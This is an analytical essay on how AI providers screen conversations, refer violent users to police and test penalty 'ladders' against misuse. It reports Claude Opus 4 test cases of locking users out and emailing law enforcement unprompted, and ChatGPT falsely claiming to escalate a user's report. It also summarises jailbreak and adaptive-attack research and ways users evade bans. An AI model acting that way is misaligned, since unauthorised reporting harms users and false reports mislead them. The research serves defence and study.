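OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without that comparison, the figure could reflect more violent users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Based on that older user count, referrals are rare, at about one for every 4 million users.

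OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

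The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they couldn't tell whether he had raised the violent ideas himself or was responding to something the model had suggested. The referral may have saved a child's life or deprived an innocent man of his freedom for nearly two months, and the arrest alone doesn't show which. A provider should send both sides of the relevant exchange, say what it doesn't know, and ask the police afterwards what they found.

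OpenAI already publishes better figures for reports about child sexual exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 of them from January to June 2026, all sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. The page also counts 28 emergency government requests for data, but it does not count referrals over violence. Child abuse images are illegal in themselves, so a reviewer can often recognise a reportable case from the file alone. A violent conversation needs interpretation, so errors are more likely.

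### Screening for a rare event

Suppose 800 million people use a service in one quarter, and 800 of them, one in a million, are seriously planning to kill someone. The provider screens users in three stages, with a classifier, then human reviewers, then investigators. Each stage correctly passes on 90 percent of the planners who reach it. The classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent users. Reviewers wrongly pass on 2 percent of those, and investigators wrongly report to the police 1 percent of the innocent users who reach them.

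| After this stage | Planners left | Innocent people left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 720 | 800,000 | 0.09% |
| First review | 648 | 16,000 | 4% |
| Investigation | 583 | 160 | 78% |

A provider that sent every flag straight to the police would report more than 1,000 innocent people for each planner. Human review makes these reports defensible, but each quarter even this careful process refers 160 innocent people to the police and misses 217 planners.

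The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If there were only 80 planners, the provider would refer 58 of them along with the same 160 innocent people, and only 27 percent of its referrals would be right. The investigator may also repeat the first reviewer's mistakes, because realistic fiction that fools one may well fool the other. If investigators wrongly referred 10 percent of the innocent people who reached them, the provider would refer 1,600 innocent people along with the 583 planners, and again only 27 percent of its referrals would be right. With both changes, under 4 percent would be right.

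The decision rule for thresholds can make a low share look acceptable. Suppose an attack would do 10,000 units of harm, the police prevent a quarter of the attacks they hear about, and a wrongful referral does 100 units of harm. Then *H* is 2,500, and the threshold is 100 ÷ 2,600, or 3.8 percent. Under these assumptions, the provider could refer all 16,648 people who remain after the first review.

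The police could not investigate that many people properly. If the number of reports cut their chance of preventing an attack to 1 percent, *H* would fall to 100 and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The rule is applied to one case at a time, but every weak referral takes police attention away from the strong ones. The provider can usually investigate further before it reports anyone, so it should compare reporting now with investigating for a few more hours. Waiting is much more dangerous when an attack may be only hours away, which is a good reason to include imminence in the criteria.

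### Whether reviewers can keep up

These error rates depend on reviewers having time to read. With 800,000 flags a quarter and five minutes for each, the provider would need about 150 people reading 35 hours a week. A team of 15 would have 30 seconds per flag.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. OpenAI's description of its procedure doesn't include the team's size or how long flags wait for review, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts. But in a job posting for an abuse investigator, OpenAI calls some of its investigative processes "highly manual" and says it wants the new hire to scale or automate them, which suggests that capacity is a problem.

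A small shortage of reviewers can cause a long delay. Suppose 8,800 flags arrive each day and the team reads 8,000, oldest first. After 60 days, 48,000 flags are waiting, and a new one waits six days before anyone opens it. A procedure for referring imminent threats to the police can't work with that delay. The provider can have a model sort flags by urgency, but a dangerous case that the model ranks too low may then wait indefinitely. Random checks would catch some of these cases, and the provider should also set a time limit for reviewing every case marked as a threat to life.

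Automation is safest for tasks that support the decision, such as collecting a user's earlier conversations, finding linked accounts and translating messages, while a person decides whether to call the police. If the software also drafts a recommendation, the reviewer should read the conversation before seeing it. Otherwise, a tired reviewer with 30 seconds may approve whatever the draft proposes. The human check, which cuts the number of innocent people affected from 800,000 to 16,000, would then have little effect.

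### Whether an agent should report a user itself

An agent that can send email could bypass human reviewers and write to the police on its own. Anthropic reported similar behavior in safety tests published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When testers gave the model a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to take initiative, it often acted boldly, in some cases locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

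Later that year, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a wider range of staged misconduct. Rates of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when the system prompt urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complex or they had other obvious options. These staged cases are a poor guide to how often agents would report a violent user in practice, but they show that a few words of instruction can change the decision. Whether an agent calls the police shouldn't depend on how a developer phrased a prompt.

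In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, at least for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that the model's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society hasn't prepared for the practice. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to model behaviour, barred its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

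These rules are sensible because an agent that has too little information to close an account also has too little to call the police, and even rare mistakes would produce many false reports. An agent that holds ten million conversations a day and wrongly contacts the police in one per million would make ten false reports a day, or 3,650 a year.

An agent could still alert the provider's staff, who have more information and can decide what to do, but this requires a working reporting channel. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had led into a month of delusions. When Brooks asked to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely claimed to be escalating the conversation for internal review. A user who believes such a claim may stop looking for help elsewhere. An agent without a reporting tool should say so and give the user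 a way to contact a person.

The provider should have staff on duty around the clock and an urgent alert that bypasses the queue, to meet the objection that review takes too long when a user says he is leaving with a gun now. An agent can also call an ambulance or the police when the user asks it to, because it is then carrying out his request rather than informing on him. The same applies when a hospital or school has set up the agent to alert named staff and has told its users so.

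### The case for a duty to warn

The best-known precedent comes from psychotherapy. A patient at the University of California told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her in 1969. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person their patient threatens. The case also shows that a report to the police may not be enough to protect that person.

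OpenAI argued on 7 December 2026 that it has no such duty. Bot Mutiny reports that the company told the court its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A therapist has training, a professional relationship and a chance to ask the patient what he meant, whereas a provider has text from hundreds of millions of strangers. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. That argument applies better to a complaint about what ChatGPT said than to a complaint that the company failed to call the police.

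Supporters of a duty can reply that OpenAI stopped being a passive carrier of messages once its staff had read the conversations and discussed a referral. At that point it may have been the only organisation that knew of the danger, and calling the police would have taken little effort. Without a legal duty, each company privately sets its own threshold for reporting and can lower its costs by employing fewer reviewers.

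Privacy is the oldest objection. People tell AI agents things they would tell nobody else, and a worker the Pulitzer Center article calls Sarah felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Al-Sibai describes widespread anger when OpenAI revealed in 2025 that it might report users who planned to harm others. A separate objection is that companies facing lawsuits for failing to report threats would probably report too many users, and an unnecessary police visit would mostly harm the user.

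A duty to report could also make people less willing to talk. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week had conversations indicating that they were considering suicide, and some people talk about violent urges because they want help resisting them. If they fear the police, they may stop talking or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The agent then has no chance to calm them, and the provider gets no warning. This is plausible, but the anger in 2025 doesn't measure how many people stopped confiding in ChatGPT. Strategic users have the most reason to keep quiet, so referrals will mostly catch people who are impulsive, distressed or careless.

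The law can also discourage providers from looking for danger. 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a South Korean lawyer's column on the case, observes that a company that looks may carry more liability than one that never does. Under Korean law, a provider that stays silent risks a negligence claim, while one that reports may have to prove that the threat to life was urgent enough to override privacy. 정 recommends settling in advance who decides and on what criteria, and keeping a record that nobody can alter.

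A narrow duty to report could meet some of these objections. It would apply when a trained reviewer has found a serious and credible threat to another person's life, and would protect a company from liability for deciding honestly to report or not to report. But OpenAI says its reviewers made no such finding in June 2025, so a duty that depended on the company's own finding would not have applied to Tumbler Ridge. To cover cases like that, the law would also have to require reasonable care in setting the threshold and staffing the review, and let a regulator inspect both. 정 similarly argues that, in the lawsuits, falling short of OpenAI's internal standard does not settle what the law required.

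Reasonable care doesn't always require calling the police. In the mailbox case, the man showed that he intended to invade his former girlfriend's privacy but gave no sign that he was about to hurt her, so a referral would be premature. Without naming him, the provider could instead report the attempt to get into her mailbox to the email company, which could then prompt her to secure the account. If he later wrote that he was on his way to her home, a reviewer would have good reason to call the police at once.

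## Testing a ladder before and after launch

A provider can find many of a ladder's faults before anyone loses an account or gets a visit from the police. The cheapest tests come first, since a mistake in a replayed conversation harms nobody:

1. Replay recorded and invented histories of mistaken, angry and strategic users.
2. Have people and models who know the rules try to beat the ladder.
3. Launch it for one group of users at a time, in random order.
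4. Audit it for as long as it runs.

If the ladder fails at any stage, the provider should fix it and repeat the replays, because a change that stops a determined attacker may also suspend more nurses.

### Replaying histories

OpenAI already tests new models with a method it calls deployment simulation, which removes the old model's replies from recent conversations and has the new model write its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a trial on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their predictions before they looked at real use. Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise the test and change its behaviour.

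To test a ladder, the provider would replay whole account histories with their dates, because expiry rules depend on the dates. It can use the histories of people who won their appeals to represent mistaken users, and those of people who swore at the agent but asked for nothing prohibited to represent angry users. The histories of strategic users should include tasks split into harmless-looking parts, like those in Brown and colleagues' covert-misuse benchmark. Before the replay, staff write down which steps of the ladder would be acceptable at each point in a history.

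The case of the man with the mailbox would make a good invented history for testing. Staff could use it to check how the agent replies on Monday and Tuesday, and whether the provider notices the following week that a new account is asking about the same address.

The provider needs many innocent histories to show that wrongful suspensions are rare. If it tests 3,000 nurses' histories and none leads to a suspension, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 300 histories, the same result only rules out rates above 1 in 100.

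Replaying recorded conversations through a new ladder shows which step the provider would take next, but not whether the user would have stopped, appealed or opened another account, because a recorded user can't react. The strategic users in the records are also the ones the provider caught, so the provider has to invent histories for the kind it missed. Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. OpenAI examined whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of volunteered chats, but pointed out that it might contain fewer sensitive uses and reflect older habits.

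### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of attacks that worked against some earlier system. Developers may have since trained their defences on those attacks, and the attacks don't change in response to a refusal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on two newer Anthropic models. Fixed disguises worked in under 0.2 percent of attempts, while the best adaptive attack worked in 5.0 percent on one model and 8.5 percent on the other.

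Fixed tests are still useful as a minimum. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set a standard that a model fails if its safeguards are weaker than ones other companies already use, though meeting the standard does not guarantee security. They also estimate that finding a method to defeat a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a field cost about $58 and $278 for the two weakest models. A provider can compare this cost with what a user would gain from misuse.

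### How recent benchmarks model the attacker

CoopGuard, the system that misleads suspected attackers, comes with a test set of 5,200 samples meant to represent an attacker who learns. Li and colleagues built the set from 100 harmful requests, adding to each a version reworded by GPT-4 and 50 jailbreak prompts of eight types. The prompts become more evasive as a sequence goes on, but the researchers prepared them in advance, so the next prompt is the same whether the system refuses, stalls or offers a decoy.

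The set is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system can resist a long series of attempts, but a poor test of decoys, which are supposed to work by changing what the attacker tries next. In a later version of the study, Li and colleagues also tested the system on an equal mix of attacks and harmless requests, and it flagged 9 percent of the harmless ones.

*MultiBreak* (2026) also uses prepared prompts, though its developers checked that the conversations stay coherent. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) compared prepared and live attackers on 466 medical questions, each with three follow-up messages. By the last message, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers to 58.6 percent of the prepared attacks. The rate was 59.7 percent when the attacker could reword its messages but had to keep the same order of tactics, and 78.8 percent when it could choose its tactics freely. Against this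 last attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with a rate similar to GPT-4.1-mini's but ended at 4.1 percent. The two models would therefore have scored about the same on a test with only one message.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let an attacking model make up to 15 attempts to manipulate an agent into breaking its instructions, such as by revealing a password. Against the three agents tested, it succeeded on the first attempt in 0 to 1 percent of contests and within 15 attempts in 7.9 to 16.8 percent, and the rate was still rising. On three tasks, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that memory won none. In a separate comparison, giving the agent a memory cut the attack success rate from 57.4 to 31.5 percent.

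Successful attacks worked again on the same agent in 67.2 percent of replays, but on a different agent in only 11.8 percent. This helps explain why a new defence looks strong when tested against an old list of attacks. The contests were artificial in some ways, since the attacker received a score after each attempt and a real user wouldn't.

| Test | Attacker's messages | Does the attacker respond to the defence? |
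|---|---|---|
| CoopGuard's set | Prepared sequences of 52 prompts | No |
| *MultiBreak* | Prepared conversations | No |
| Sheoran and Hao | Fixed, reworded or freely chosen | Only in the last two versions |
| Jain and colleagues | Written live, over up to 15 attempts | Yes |

### Testing the whole ladder

In these four tests, the attacker has no account to lose. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a provider could include bans. The provider pays skilled testers for each harmful request they get answered and measures how long they take. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score, because banning them every time would leave them waiting for accounts for much of the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

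Suppose a tester succeeds after 12 hours and six of these simulated bans. The total is 15 hours if each new account takes half an hour to get, and 72 hours if each takes ten. The provider should also clear the account's history after each simulated ban, or its monitor will have evidence that it wouldn't have against a new account. Testers can't buy stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much time a criminal would save by buying them.

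A provider can run more tests by using models as attackers, but it has to check that they are attacking. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet as the attacker, it refused to write the last message in 54 percent of conversations. Their software passed these refusals to the model being tested as if a user had written them, which spoiled the results.

Tests of a ladder should include users with ordinary work to finish as well as attackers. *Robust Critics* (2026) measures both how often a defence stops simulated attackers and how often harmless users get a correct, safe answer. Its researchers built their own simulator because no standard one existed for users who act over several steps. Results for harmless users can change the verdict on a defence. Sheoran and Hao tested a classifier that cut unsafe answers at the last message from 78.8 to 26.6 percent but also flagged 45 of 100 harmless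 questions. Those questions were chosen to look dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

### Measures and how they mislead

A high refusal rate is weak evidence that a ladder works. If a user makes 20 attempts and gets 19 refusals and one working answer, the refusal rate is 95 percent even though he got what he wanted. An agent could also reach 100 percent by refusing everyone.

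A large number of bans is just as ambiguous. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, then 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect more users, more misuse, better detection or more mistaken bans. The totals also include bans for reasons other than misuse, and may count the same person once for each account they lose.

Appeals reveal some mistaken bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. In the following six months, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. Either its bans had become less accurate or its reviewers had become better at finding mistakes. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. That estimate is probably far too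 high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but 42,000 is probably too low.

| Measure | How it can mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful successes per user over time | It falls if users get better at hiding them | Use the same hired testers to measure detection before and after |
| Steps used before misuse stops | A user who moves to another account seems to have stopped | Follow linked accounts for several months |
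| Penalties on legitimate users, by group | Reviewers may not recognise legitimate work | Check a sample against contracts or clients |
| Return after a penalty | The provider counts only the returns it can link | Have testers return under new accounts |
| Appeals upheld | The number is low if people can't find the form | Review random penalties that nobody appealed |
| Time to human review | A good average can hide urgent cases that wait for days | Report the slowest 1 percent and reviewers' accuracy |

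The provider can also use the check on returning users to correct its count of them. If it recognises 60 of 100 returning testers and 300 returning real users, the true number of returning real users is probably nearer 500. This correction is rough because testers may be easier or harder to recognise than real users.

The measures also need to be read together. A provider that closes every account at the first flag will stop misuse in only one step, but it will score terribly on penalties to legitimate users.

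### Launching in random order

Before launch, the provider can run the ladder for a few weeks and record each step without taking it. Staff then read a sample of the proposed suspensions and correct the worst mistakes.

The provider can launch the new ladder using the stepped-wedge design from the police trials, with six groups of users switching to it in random order, one group a month. It should decide in advance what would stop the launch, such as reviewers finding that more than 5 percent of suspensions of users in any one profession were mistakes. Changes to the model or classifier should reach every group at once. Urgent protections, such as human review of a threat to someone's life, should cover everyone from the start.

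The groups can be regions or random sets of accounts. Regions usually keep friends and colleagues under the same rules, but they differ in language, law and local events. Random sets are more alike, and the provider can keep linked accounts, households and workplaces together, but a strategic user may have an unlinked account in another set. Suppose two equal groups would each have 100 harmful successes, and ten of these move from the group with the ladder to the group without it. The counts become 90 and 110, so the ladder appears to reduce harmful successes by 18 percent although it has prevented none. A provider that expects users to switch accounts this way should prefer regions, even though some users will disguise their location.

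### How many users the trial needs

Suppose one user in 100,000 obtains seriously harmful help each month, and the provider wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent fall at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it compares two equal groups for a month, the number of users it needs in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)².

Here *r₁* is the monthly rate without the ladder, 0.00001, and *r₂* is the rate with it, 0.0000075. The test needs about 22 million users per group, or 44 million in total. The provider would expect about 220 harmful successes in the group without the ladder and 165 in the group with it.

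A longer trial needs fewer users. Over seven months, two groups of about 3.1 million users each would be enough if the rates stayed steady. The staged launch would need about 20 million users over the same period, including one month before the first group switches. It needs more because in many months most of the groups are under the same rules, and the analysis also has to account for lasting differences between groups. However, the staged launch gives everyone the ladder by the end.

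These are minimum numbers, because they assume that successes are independent and that the provider finds all of them. If it finds half, it needs twice as many users. A change in detection is more serious, because adding users would only make the provider more confident in the wrong answer. If users learn to hide and the share of successes that the provider finds drops from 80 to 60 percent, the recorded number falls by 25 percent while the real number stays the same.

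While it waits for enough data, the provider could measure the share of users who make another confirmed attempt at misuse within 30 days of the ladder's first response. Suppose one user in 1,000 makes a confirmed first attempt each month, and 40 percent of them try again. To detect a fall from 40 to 30 percent, the provider needs about 350 users who make a first attempt in each group, or about 350,000 users per group in total. That is roughly a sixtieth of the number it would need if it counted harmful successes instead.

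Fewer renewed attempts would be encouraging but would not guarantee less harm. Similarly, better communication in Virginia Beach did not reduce the use of force. The ladder might discourage careless users while strategic ones continue in ways that are harder to detect. The provider should therefore count attempts across linked accounts, repeat the test with hired opponents during the launch, and keep counting harmful successes.

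### Signs that a ladder is failing

Attackers keep learning after launch, so Clymer and colleagues propose that testers continue their work and that the provider fix any dangerous weakness within a month or restrict access to the model. They acknowledge that a month is an arbitrary limit and would be too slow if someone could cause great harm within days. Their approach is designed for large-scale harm, so the provider needs its own records to find more ordinary failures.

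A cluster of accounts just below a threshold suggests that users have worked out where it is. Suppose the provider suspends accounts at a risk score of 3, and finds 10,000 accounts with scores between 2.6 and 2.8 but 25,000 between 2.8 and 3. The cluster could also mean that a warning at 2.8 is stopping users before they reach 3. The timing of later attempts helps to distinguish the two explanations. A user who heeded the warning goes back to ordinary work, while a strategic user waits for their score to drop and tries again within a day or two.

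A rise in new accounts after a wave of bans is another bad sign, particularly if their users ask about the same targets as the banned users did. Some of the new accounts may belong to people who were wrongly banned, gave up on an appeal and needed to get back to work. The remedy for them is to speed up appeals rather than improve the detection of new accounts.

Penalties may also be concentrated in one profession. If security professionals make up 2 percent of users and 40 percent of suspensions, they are about 33 times as likely as other users to be suspended. That alone doesn't prove the ladder is unfair, since some people may misuse the agent and call it security work. An auditor can take a random sample of the suspensions and ask clients and employers whether the work was authorised. If most of it was, the provider should stop suspending people on that kind of evidence until it has fixed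 the problem.

Staff who almost always choose the next step up have turned a flexible ladder into a fixed one. An auditor can give them old cases with the earlier penalties hidden and see whether they choose differently. The same test works for a language model that recommends penalties. The records should also show users moving back down the ladder. If none of the users restricted in January have regained full access by June, the auditor should read some of their conversations to find out whether they kept breaking the rules or the provider forgot to lift the restrictions.
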